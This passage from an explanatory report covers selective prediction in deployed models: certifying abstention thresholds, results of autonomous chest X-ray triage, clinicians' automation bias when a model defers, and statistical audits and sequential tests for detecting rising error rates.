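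Gogulapati compared five scores: the highest class probability, entropy, distance, and two combinations fitted by logistic regression on 1,000 separate images. Each score was tested with 21 candidate cut-offs, fixed before calibration, on calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. This made 315 rules (5 × 21 × 3), and a Bonferroni correction covered them all at 95% confidence. The table gives the share of test images accepted with a 5% error limit.

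| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the most trusted half of test images | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | None certified | None certified | 62.0% |
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | None certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

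Adding distance made the score worse at every calibration size. With 1,000 calibration images, the rule based on all three signals had lower coverage than the rule based on entropy and a higher test error rate, 2.21% compared with 2.05%. At a 10% error limit, the two rules accepted almost the same share of images, 93.8% and 94.0%, but that limit is uninformative because the classifier was wrong on only 7.1% of all test images.

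Confidence did better with 250 images, but this was partly luck. With a correction for 315 rules, a cut-off can meet the 5% limit at about 70% coverage only if it accepts at least 171 calibration images without an error. At the error rates seen in the test, entropy had about a one-in-three chance of this, and the combination of all three had about a 6% chance. The larger calibration sets contained the smaller ones, so they are not independent repeats. Someone who used one score and one calibration size would have to correct for only 21 rules, and 118 images without an error would be enough.

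Gogulapati suggests several explanations but tests none. Distance may mostly repeat what confidence already shows, or this simple version of it may be too weak. The fitting method may also be at fault, because logistic regression is fitted to give accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking. The combination of all three had a slightly lower calibration error than the one without distance (0.019 against 0.026), even though it ranked errors much worse. Most of the harm was among confident images, where small changes in the score can reorder many cases. At 90% coverage, the difference was small, with 286 errors against 281.

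The experiment used one architecture and one training run. Resampling the test images gave a 95% range of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss in AUROC, but this range does not include variation from retraining the network. Gogulapati tested only combined scores with fixed weights, not two separate gates. Most importantly, every image came from CIFAR-10. The code can produce corrupted images, but this run used none, and Gogulapati states that the name ShiftGuard is not evidence that the method detects distribution shift.

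### Tests that include foreign images

The two-gate tests by Li and colleagues in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* did include foreign images. The gains were also larger for plainly different images than for similar-looking ones with a network trained on ImageNet and Mahalanobis distance as the surprise score. Using both scores instead of confidence alone lowered the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 9.8% to 7.7% for plainly different images and from 24.1% to 22.6% for similar-looking ones. Mahalanobis distance alone was slightly worse than confidence alone on both kinds, so the gain came from using the two together.

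The same benchmark included the combined scores from *Plugin estimators*. On ImageNet, they did slightly worse than confidence alone, with average error rates of about 24.5% and 10.2%. This is not a fair comparison between gates and combined scores, because the combined scores used different surprise scores and the figures for two gates are based on the best pair of thresholds for the test images at each level of coverage.

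Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test without that advantage. They chose thresholds for a network trained on CIFAR-100 using validation images mixed with foreign images from CIFAR-10. They then applied the same thresholds to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. They measured F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, counting an ordinary image as a success if the system accepted it and classified it correctly.

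| Rule | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Surprise only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

When the thresholds were chosen in advance, adding the second gate still improved on the confidence threshold alone, but by only 1.6 points. Using thresholds chosen for a different kind of foreign image lowered the two-gate rule's result by 5.9 points. With both gates, the best confidence threshold was 0.927 on the validation images and 0.371 on the test images. The test covered one network, one surprise score and one change of foreign images, so the size of the gain may not hold elsewhere.

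### Why ordinary cases cannot settle the question

ShiftGuard and the joint benchmark do not contradict each other. When no case is foreign, the ideal rule uses only the probability of an error, so a surprise score can help only by correcting mistakes in the model's confidence. A test on ordinary cases therefore mainly measures the drawbacks of the surprise check and cannot show its main benefit, which is stopping confident errors on foreign cases.

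To decide whether the check is worthwhile, the office must combine that cost with a separate estimate of how many foreign claims the check catches. In the earlier example, the check sends 200 correct claims to review for every 10,000 ordinary ones, which costs 5 each, or 1,000 in total. For every 100 foreign claims, it catches 60, half of which would have led to errors costing 250 each. After paying for the 60 reviews, the office saves 7,200. The check therefore pays for itself if at least 14 foreign claims arrive for every 10,000 ordinary ones.

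If the foreign claims look more like ordinary ones and the check catches only 10 in 100, the saving falls to 1,200 and the break-even point rises to 83. The false-alarm rate on ordinary claims does not change.

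## Results on real workloads

Most of the tests described so far used fixed collections of cases, but chest X-rays show how thresholds behave in everyday work, because hospitals and screening centres take so many of them. Software scores each image and uses a cut-off to select those normal enough to skip the radiologist. Marking an image normal therefore counts as automatic acceptance, and an abnormality in an accepted image counts as an error.

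A retrospective study runs the software on stored images, while a prospective one follows new images as they arrive. A prospective study is silent if radiologists still read every image and the software's output does not affect care. Studies in which nobody reads the accepted images are rare, partly for legal reasons. United Kingdom law currently prohibits fully automatic reporting because a person must sign off every report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

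### Screening centres and hospitals

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective, in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. They report coverage of 15.0% to 99.8% and a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%, meaning the software sent 97.8% of abnormal images to a radiologist. Although they rate the certainty of this evidence as low, they conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. They work at the Moscow centre that ran the larger of the two prospective studies.

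The review's coverage figures mix two quantities: the share of all images that the software accepted and, for a Danish and a Dutch study, the share of normal images that it recognised (28% and 53%). In the Danish study, the software accepted only 130 of 1,529 images, or 8.5%. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, a news item from the radiology society RSNA, gives 11.6% for the outpatients in that study. The review's "weighted average" coverage of 42.3% is the plain average of its 12 rows. Weighting by the number of images gives about 77%, because two studies had more than a million images each.

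The next table recalculates the results for six of the studies. Most of the counts behind it are the review's reconstructions from published percentages.

| Country and patients | Type of study | Images | Coverage | Accepted-set error rate | Share of abnormal images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | Retrospective | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | Retrospective | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
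| Russia, preventive check-ups | Prospective, silent | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.13% | Unknown |
| Singapore, one hospital | Prospective | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Netherlands, two hospitals, conservative cut-off | Retrospective | 1,670 | 18.8% | 19.1% | 5.0% |
| Denmark, several hospitals | Retrospective | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

The studies define "abnormal" differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The Indian result shows why a low error rate among accepted cases can mislead. In that study, 0.3% of the images were abnormal, so a program that marked every image normal would have had an error rate of 0.3%. The real program had an error rate of 0.10% but missed a third of the abnormal images. Where errors are this rare, an organisation also needs a limit on the share of abnormal cases that the system accepts.

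The mix of patients can matter more than the software. Vasilev and colleagues project what would happen to 10,000 patients if the software had the pooled sensitivity of 97.8% and correctly accepted 94.8% of normal images:

| Share of images that are abnormal | Images accepted | Abnormal images among them | Accepted-set error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,461 | 0 | Below 0.01% |
| 45% | 5,313 | 99 | 1.9% |
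| 85% | 1,609 | 187 | 11.6% |

A cut-off that just meets a 2% target in the second row would give a rate almost six times as high in the third, even though the software recognises each kind of image equally well in both.

### A cut-off meant to miss nothing

The Moscow study, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (2025), used three programs with cut-offs set for a sensitivity of 100%. The stated 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity was 100% to 100%. Like the zero-width interval that the textbook formula gives for three valid claims out of three, this does not show that the cut-offs would be safe on new images.

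*The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programs marked 315,491 of 575,549 images normal from May to September 2024, and that 411 of those showed an abnormality. Because radiologists still read every image, the misses harmed nobody, and the 43.7% cut in costs that the review credits to the study must be a calculated saving rather than an actual one.

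In the original study, 0.05% of all images were clinically significant misses. Among accepted images alone, the rate was 0.09%, or 0.13% including minor findings. Both of these rates are minimums because they exclude any abnormalities that the experts checking the results also overlooked.

The study's other figures are less certain. The review lists no false alarms among the 260,058 images it counts as flagged, which would mean the programs recognised every normal image. But in an earlier test on a limited dataset, also cited in the review, software tuned to 100% sensitivity recognised only 77.4% of normal images. The review probably counts every flagged image as abnormal. If so, it overstates how many abnormal images the programs detected, and the 99.9% sensitivity it reports is too high.

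In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) classed 290 of the 411 misses as clinically significant. Of these, 188 were infiltrates or consolidations, cloudy areas that can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis. Another 78 were small dense spots, 12 of them more than 10 mm across. The remaining 24 included fluid around the lung, partly collapsed lungs and cavities. Most of the 121 minor misses were healed fractures or calcium deposits.

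Many of the software's serious misses were in patients who should not have been in a screening programme. Of the 188 patients with infiltrates or consolidations, 161 had signs of an acute respiratory illness. One was a 28-year-old with a fever and a productive cough, whose image showed a shadow 103 mm across. Doctors should have sent these patients for a diagnostic X-ray, which would have kept them out of the automatic sorting. Another 19 images were follow-ups of known disease. In nine of them, the software missed disease that it had marked on the earlier image.

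In 198 of the 290 serious cases, the patient's history or earlier images contained useful information that the programs did not use. Checking the referral form and medical record before sorting could have caught many of these cases without changing the cut-off. Similarly, a claims office could exclude claims with an open fraud investigation before applying either threshold.

Bazhin and colleagues also tested whether a second program would catch what the first had missed. Second programs caught 130 of the 411 misses, including 74 of the 290 serious ones. One program caught about 36% of the misses it received, while another caught none of 53. All the programs had supposedly been tuned to miss nothing, so their errors evidently overlapped heavily. The researchers estimate that requiring two programs to agree could cut the benefit of sorting by 15% to 20%, because each would flag some normal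 images that the other accepts.

### One program at two cut-offs

Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran a commercial program on 1,670 images taken in two Dutch hospitals in October 2016. The program scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100. The researchers marked an image normal if 100 minus its highest score was above a cut-off. Three chest radiologists had independently graded every image.

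| Radiologists' grade | All images | Marked normal at the vendor's cut-off | Marked normal at the conservative cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 479 | 442 | 254 |
| Clinically irrelevant, such as a medical device | 332 | 202 | 45 |
| Clinically relevant, such as an enlarged heart | 339 | 81 | 11 |
| Urgent, such as a lung mass | 501 | 28 | 4 |
| Critical, such as air around the lung | 19 | 0 | 0 |
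| Total | 1,670 | 753 | 314 |

The accepted-set error rate depends on which findings count as errors. At the conservative cut-off, it is 19.1% for any finding, 4.8% for relevant or worse, and 1.3% for urgent or worse. At the vendor's cut-off, the figures are 41.3%, 14.5% and 3.7%. The vendor chose its cut-off for pointing out abnormalities to a radiologist, who would still look at the image. More misses are tolerable in that use than when no radiologist looks at the image.

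One of the four urgent findings missed at the conservative cut-off was clearly serious. It was a mass near the point where the airways enter the lung, which all three radiologists had graded urgent and a CT scan confirmed. The others were a small cloudy area that no CT scan confirmed, suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis, and a spot that CT scans showed to be a stable lymph node. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that the program missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. An abnormality outside its ten categories may not raise any of their scores, and the program would then rate the image normal with high confidence.

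These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested the conservative cut-off on the same images they had used to set it, choosing it so that 5% of the abnormal images would pass. Even if the cut-off had been fixed in advance, four urgent misses among 314 accepted images would give a 95% upper bound of 2.9% on the rate of urgent misses among accepted images. No critical finding got through at either cut-off, but with only 19 critical images, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for critical findings is 14.6%.

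The researchers had also removed 410 bedside, children's and incomplete images, some of them by eye. A live system would have to recognise such images itself, using a surprise threshold or simple rules on the type of examination. If these images were counted, the conservative cut-off would remove 15.1% of the workload instead of 18.8%. The share of reading time saved would be smaller still, because radiologists read normal images faster than difficult ones.

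### Separate cut-offs for inpatients and outpatients

In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025), Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues retrospectively applied one AI program to a year of routine chest X-rays from a Munich university hospital. Some of the researchers work for the medical-technology company Siemens Healthineers. The program raises an alert when its score for a finding exceeds a cut-off. At the vendor's cut-off for fluid around the lung, it detected 76.3% of cases among inpatients but only 46.8% among outpatients.

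To set new cut-offs, the researchers measured sensitivity on 563 images selected to include plenty of disease. They then counted how many alerts each possible cut-off would cause among 11,900 inpatient and 3,619 outpatient images. They lowered the cut-off until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than one point. A radiologist who had not read the first set then checked 200 random images from each group. The table shows the sensitivity on those images, with the group's alert rate in brackets.

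| Finding and group | Vendor's cut-off | New cut-off for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 46.8% (10.6%) | 87.2% (44.0%) |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 76.3% (40.6%) | 93.5% (59.1%) |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 53.2% (18.2%) | 97.9% (69.9%) |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 58.6% (33.8%) | 82.8% (56.8%) |
| Air around the lung, outpatients | 80.0% (4.6%) | 80.0% (20.4%) |
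| Air around the lung, inpatients | 76.0% (12.4%) | 76.0% (13.9%) |
| Nodules, outpatients | 81.3% (26.9%) | 93.8% (65.4%) |
| Nodules, inpatients | 90.9% (38.7%) | 90.9% (22.0%) |

For inpatient nodules, the vendor's cut-off was too low. Raising it removed more than 40% of the alerts without missing any more nodules, although the sample contained only 11. Most of the other new cut-offs caught more disease but produced many more alerts. If a hospital let outpatient images without alerts skip the radiologist, the new cut-off for consolidation alone would limit these to about 30% of outpatient images.

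The rule for choosing the cut-offs also gives more weight to a rare finding than to a common one. About 23.5% of outpatients had fluid around the lung, so at the chosen cut-off, finding one more case takes about four more alerts. Only 2.5% had air around the lung, so finding one more case takes about 40. Accepting that many alerts may be reasonable for a dangerous condition, but the hospital should base that decision on the harm a missed case would cause. In the check on 200 outpatients, the new cut-off for air around the lung more than quadrupled the alert rate and found no additional case among the five present.

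### Reviewers who know that the model abstained

Sending a case to a person does not guarantee the right answer. In the Danish study, the software flagged 99.1% of abnormal images, while radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original hospital reports. This comparison favours the software because it also flagged 72% of the normal images. Schalekamp and colleagues note that radiologists identified a larger share of the critical abnormalities, 93.5%. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see ordinary images may tire faster and become less sure of what normal looks like, but give no measurements.

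Telling reviewers that a model has abstained may change their judgement too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 259 clinicians from nine American states, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

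Each clinician first handled three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw the model's prediction for every condition. For the other group, the system withheld the predictions that were wrong, plus a few that were right, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. The table covers only conditions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

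| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its normal level, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. Their diagnoses followed the same pattern. Overall accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, which could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

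Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the predictions still displayed may have drawn attention away from the withheld ones. In an earlier wildlife-conservation study they cite, the model's answer was either shown in full or withheld entirely, and withholding it reduced the harm from the model's errors. The risk may therefore be greatest when a system answers only part of a case. For example, if software fills in 17 of the 20 fields on an invoice, a reviewer may assume that the other three are meant to be blank.

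Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by only 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training might help, but the experiment was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians. Tiredness could also explain part of the rise, which was almost the same in the experiment's two groups, because the cases without AI always came first. The clinicians were answering an online survey and might have been more careful with real patients.

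The experiment also selected predictions better than any real threshold could, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong one. In practice, some wrong predictions would get through and mislead clinicians.

Many evaluations of selective prediction combine stored human decisions with stored model outputs, which assumes that people decide an abstained case as they would without a model. The kidney study avoided this assumption by using another model in place of human reviewers. A claims office that measured its reviewers' error rate before introducing a model may be using too low a figure in its cost rule. If working alongside the model raises that rate from 1% to 3%, the confidence cut-off in the earlier cost example falls from 0.97 to 0.95. The office should therefore measure reviewers' errors on claims the model has passed to them, with the same screen and messages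 they see at work.

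## Checking and resetting thresholds in use

Reviewers see only the claims that failed a threshold, so nobody records whether the automatic decisions on the other claims were right (another case of selective labels). Complaints reveal only some of the errors, because customers may object when the office refuses a valid claim but rarely do when it makes an undeserved payment.

To audit the model, the office draws a random sample of accepted claims each month, and a person decides each one without seeing the model's output. If staff picked the claims themselves, they might choose suspicious ones, and the audit would overstate the error rate. The office may check large claims more often than small ones, as long as it knows each claim's chance of selection and weights the results to correct for the unequal chances.

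### How many decisions to audit

Suppose the office has grown and now makes 10,000 automatic decisions a month, of which it audits 200. At a true error rate of 2%, it expects to find 4 errors in the audit. If it raises an alarm at 8 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time while the rate is still 2%. If the rate doubles to 4%, it will raise the alarm only about 55% of the time. Larger audits detect the doubling more often. In each row below, the alarm count is the lowest that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

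| Decisions audited | Alarm at | Chance of alarm at a 2% error rate | Chance of alarm at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 errors | 4.9% | 55% |
| 400 | 14 errors | 3.3% | 73% |
| 600 | 19 errors | 3.6% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 29 errors | 3.3% | 97% |

The office can also reach 600 by combining three months of audits, but the 88% then applies only if the error rate was 4% in all three. If the rate doubled only in the last month, the three-month count reaches 19 about 25% of the time, so the last month's audit alone is more likely to detect the change.

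With the costs used earlier, auditing 200 claims a month costs 1,000. If the error rate is 4% instead of 2% for a month, the 200 extra errors cost 50,000. On these figures, a larger audit is easily worth its price unless reviewers are already busy.

Deng (2026) measured this limit in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by simulating audits on historical fraud data. In the main e-commerce test, outcomes arrived three days late, and a system approved payments automatically only where the audits supported it. Auditing 5% of payments sent 27.0% of all payments to a person, counting ordinary reviews and audits. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automation. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits used up the time that automation had saved.

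### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If the true error rate stays at exactly 2%, the 4.9% chance of a false alarm each month gives the office a 45% chance of at least one within a year and a 95% chance within five. If the true rate is 1.2%, the chance within a year is only about 4%. Waiting for 11 errors before raising an alarm would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm at a true rate of 2% to about 3%, but one month's audit would then have only an 18% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

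Some sequential tests keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often the office looks. The office keeps a running number that starts at 1 and updates it after every audited decision:

> wrong decision: multiply by 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2
>
> correct decision: multiply by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.98

The office raises an alarm when the number reaches 20. At a true error rate of 2%, the multiplier averages 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98) = 1, and at lower rates it averages less. Statisticians call such a number an e-process. If the office stops when the number first reaches 20, the average value at stopping is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality (1939), holds even if the error rate varies, as long as each audited decision has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, given the earlier results.

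If the error rate is 4% from the start, the sequential test's number reaches 20 after about 400 audited decisions, or two months. The monthly alarm at 8 errors takes about 1.8 months on average, so the sequential test is nearly as fast and has far fewer false alarms.

It is much slower after a long good period. A year of audits at a 1.2% error rate typically shrinks the number to less than a trillionth, and climbing back to 20 at a 4% error rate would take about 20 months. *When Your Model Stops Working* solves this problem by starting a new product at every case and adding them all up with decreasing weights. An office could start one each month and give the product from month *t* this weight:

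> 1 ÷ (*t* × (*t* + 1))

The weights add up to 1, so the 5% limit still holds for the weighted total. The product that starts in month 12 has a weight of 1/156, so it must reach 3,120 to raise the alarm by itself, which takes about five months at a 4% error rate.

### Monitoring the average since launch

Another kind of test compares the error rate with its level before launch. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed it in 2022 under the name risk monitoring. It tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate over the whole period since launch, and raises an alarm if:

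> lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the pre-launch error rate + tolerance

The lower bound is a confidence sequence, meaning that with a chosen probability it is correct at every moment simultaneously. The method requires independent cases and losses within a fixed range, but the cases can change in any way.

An average over the whole period reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate was 2% for 24 months and then rises to 4%, the average takes another 24 months to reach 3%. The method is therefore better suited to detecting lasting damage than a sudden fault.

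Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of audits this takes by adding a second model's judgements. Suppose reviewers find 5 errors in 200 audited claims (2.5%). A second model, asked to spot wrong decisions, marks 7 of the same 200 (3.5%) and 294 of the other 9,800 (3.0%). The estimate is:

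> 3.0% + (2.5% − 3.5%) = 2.0%

The bracket corrects the second model's bias, so a poor model adds noise but the estimate is still right on average. To limit that noise, Zhang and colleagues multiply both terms that use this model by a weight that falls when its past judgements were unhelpful. The guarantee requires that the audited claims come from the same source as the others, which a random draw ensures, and that each month's weight depends only on earlier data.

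If the second model's marks correlate at 0.7 with the true errors, the estimate is about as precise as one from an audit nearly twice the size. The alarm improves less, because the combined estimate can fall below 0% or above 100%, and the bound has to allow for that wider range.

In their experiments, one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones arrived at each step. The first test gradually added noise to photographs that a classifier was sorting. The second gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards.

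| Test | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels and a second model | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The second model shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. The alarm for the questions came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the second model, and at step 509 with a small open model. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so an office that allows only 5% would see longer delays in all of these cases.

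### Monitoring calibration

A model's confidence scores can become miscalibrated while its accuracy stays the same. *When Your Model Stops Working* monitors the calibration of models that predict a probability distribution over outcomes. If a model forecasts the cost of a repair, the method records where the actual cost falls within the forecast, such as at its 90th percentile. It then ranks each new percentile among the earlier ones, as in computing a conformal p-value. A running product like the one above grows when some ranks become more common than others.

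The paper tested the method on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The method raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change that affected everything, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in one part of the data and spread. ADWIN, an older detector, was faster in all three tests (27, 27 and 115 cases) and raised fewer false alarms, but it has no limit on false alarms over an unlimited period. Four other standard detectors, run with default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

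Every monitored case needs a known outcome. At 200 audits a month, auditing 77 cases takes less than two weeks, but auditing 1,919 takes almost ten months. The method also raises an alarm when calibration improves, but not when the model was badly calibrated from the start and stays that way.

### What the surprise score can see

An audit alarm shows that errors have increased, but not why. The cause may be a change in the inputs, in how inputs relate to outcomes, or in the model itself. The surprise score detects only some of these changes.

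| Change | Example | Does the surprise score detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The first claims for home batteries | Often |
| A new mix of familiar inputs | More claims from small businesses | No, because each claim looks ordinary |
| Inputs relate differently to outcomes | A court ruling makes seepage claims payable | No, because the claims look the same |
| A different model | The supplier updates the model | Not if the score uses the claim's own fields |

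If the surprise score uses the model's internal features, updating the model changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. The office has to score its past claims again and set a new threshold.

A change in the mix of claims can raise the error rate substantially even when no individual claim is unusual. In the earlier example, errors affected 1.1% of accepted household claims and 10% of accepted business claims. If business claims grow from a tenth to a fifth of accepted claims, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.9%.

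Inputs can also change without raising the error rate. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied an income model from California to two other places whose inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses unusual inputs only to decide when to collect more labels, and raises alarms based on the labels alone.

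Cao proves what this can save. Suppose the office normally audits a share *b* of its decisions and can audit more once its own results look bad, but ignores the inputs. In the worst case, its delay, counted in decisions, is at least about:

> log *A* ÷ *h* + 1 ÷ *b*

*A* is the alarm level and *h* measures how far the new error rate is above the limit. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence when every decision has a label. The second is the wait for the next audit. If the harmful change also alters the inputs, a rule that monitors them can avoid that wait.

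Auditing intensively once something looks wrong brings the larger practical gain. The 400 audited decisions in the sequential test take two months at 200 a month, but little more than a day if the office audits every automatic decision. But a harmless change in the inputs can trigger requests for almost every label under Cao's rule. The office also still needs its ordinary random audits, because a court ruling can change which decisions are correct without changing the inputs.

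Some models are designed to adjust themselves to new inputs while in use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor such models without new labels by treating low confidence as a sign of error. Suppose 8% of calibration claims had low confidence but were decided correctly. If 15% of new claims have low confidence, at least 7% of new claims are decided wrongly, provided that the share with low confidence but correct decisions has not grown by more than the share of new claims with high confidence but wrong decisions. Checking that condition requires labels for the new claims.

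A fixed confidence cut-off fails when a model updates itself in use, because some updating methods train the model to be more confident whether or not it is more often right. Schirmer and colleagues recompute their cut-off after each update, using the same 1,000 labelled cases, so their method needs no new labels. In their tests on severely distorted photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 steps. It also detected a model that had begun to give every image the same answer. But in Zhang and colleagues' test with noisy photographs, where the model did not update itself, the same method never raised an alarm. It is therefore useful alongside audits but cannot replace them.

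### Responding to an alarm

Raising the confidence threshold is the quickest response. The office can move from 0.95 to 0.99 the same day, but the old certificate for 0.99 does not apply to the changed claims. A higher threshold helps only if the model still tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It does little after the court ruling, because the model may wrongly refuse seepage claims with very high confidence. The audits can show whether the new threshold works, but certifying a 2% error limit takes at least 149 audited claims that score 0.99 or higher, with no errors among them. If scores are distributed as before, only about 120 of the 200 claims audited each month score that high, so certification takes more than one month.

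Reweighting past claims keeps the guarantee if only the mix has changed, every kind of new claim appears in the records, and the office knows the weights. Suppose large claims grow from 20% to 40% of accepted claims, so the weights are again 2 for large claims and 0.75 for small ones. The Clopper-Pearson formula does not work with weighted counts, but the office can use the weights to select claims at random. Of the 1,000 claims accepted at a threshold of 0.95, it keeps all 200 large ones and keeps each of the 800 small ones with probability 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.375. This leaves about 500 claims with the new mix, to which the formula applies. If 6 of them are errors, the 95% bound is 2.4%, so the threshold fails. The office can lose its certificate just because the sample is smaller, even if the error rate has not changed.

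Recalibrating on recent claims also works when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Refitting the scores does not restore the guarantee by itself, so the office must then certify a threshold on recent claims that it did not use for the refit. At a past error rate of 1%, certification takes about 600 accepted claims, or three months of ordinary audits. The new certificate covers the period those claims come from, and applies to the next month only if nothing changes again. The office must also replace outdated surprise scores.

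Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a repair procedure of this kind on a filter for unsafe chatbot conversations. A small add-on estimates when the filter is wrong and corrects it. After an alarm, people label recent conversations, and the system refits the add-on on some of them and tests it on others. The system accepts the repair only if the results are about as good as before the conversations changed. Otherwise it requests more labels, and if the label budget runs out, it passes the problem to engineers, who retrain the filter. In 100 simulated episodes with new kinds of harmful content, the repair succeeded in 79 within the label budget, and in 87 when labelling was limited only by the amount of data available. The alarm uses no labels, so it can miss a change that doesn't affect the add-on's estimates.

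### How long evidence lasts

Deng shows that past audits alone can never certify today's error rate. The records up to this morning could be identical whether today's automatic decisions are all right or all wrong. The organisation therefore has to assume a limit on how fast errors can increase, and Deng adds that allowance to the usual bound:

> upper bound from audits + largest daily rise × average age of the audits in days ≤ error limit

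On one day in the e-commerce data, the system had 6,643 audited payments, which were 15.2 days old on average and included 85 errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. With no allowance for change, the system approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments automatically, and 1.48% of those later proved fraudulent. With an allowance of even 0.007 percentage points a day, the system would have lost permission to approve this group of payments automatically.

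Over the whole test, the system automated 84.4% of payments with no allowance, 53.0% with an allowance of 0.02 points a day, 5.4% with 0.05 and none with 0.1. But setting the allowance too low makes unsafe automation more likely. In separate simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, automation was wrongly permitted at most 4.1% of the time with the correct allowance. Halving the allowance raised that maximum to 60.6%, and omitting it raised it to almost 100%. Deng's own audit history was too sparse to estimate a useful value, so managers must choose the allowance by judgement and defend their choice.

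### Stopping and restarting automation

Deng's system automates a group of cases only while recent evidence supports it. Otherwise, it sends the group back to reviewers. This is much stricter than automating until an alarm sounds. With 200 audits, the office can certify a 2% limit only if it finds no errors. At a true error rate of 1.2%, that happens in about 9% of months, so the office would need to pool about five months of audits or check more claims. An alarm rule keeps automation running in nearly all months when the error rate is 1.2%, but also in 45% of months when it is 4%.

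A reasonable compromise is to use both and write the rules down before launch. A monthly count of 8 errors may be due to chance, so it could trigger a larger audit within days. Automatic acceptance would stop if the sequential test reached its limit, audit results stopped arriving, the supplier changed the model, or the last certificate passed a fixed age. The office need not stop everything at once. Deng certifies approvals and refusals separately, and in two of the three main datasets the evidence never supported automatic refusal.

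Stopping automated decisions is the only response that needs no statistical assumption, because the system then makes no decisions that could be wrong. But reviewers also make mistakes, and they now have 10,000 more claims a month to decide. If they cannot handle that many, the office needs a plan for which claims will wait.

Stopping automated decisions also lets the office collect the missing evidence, because the model can keep running on every claim while reviewers decide without seeing its output. At this volume, 600 claims that the old threshold would have accepted arrive in about two days. Once reviewers have verified the outcomes, the office can test its thresholds on these claims and restart with a new certificate, as long as it decided in advance which thresholds to test and how many claims to use.
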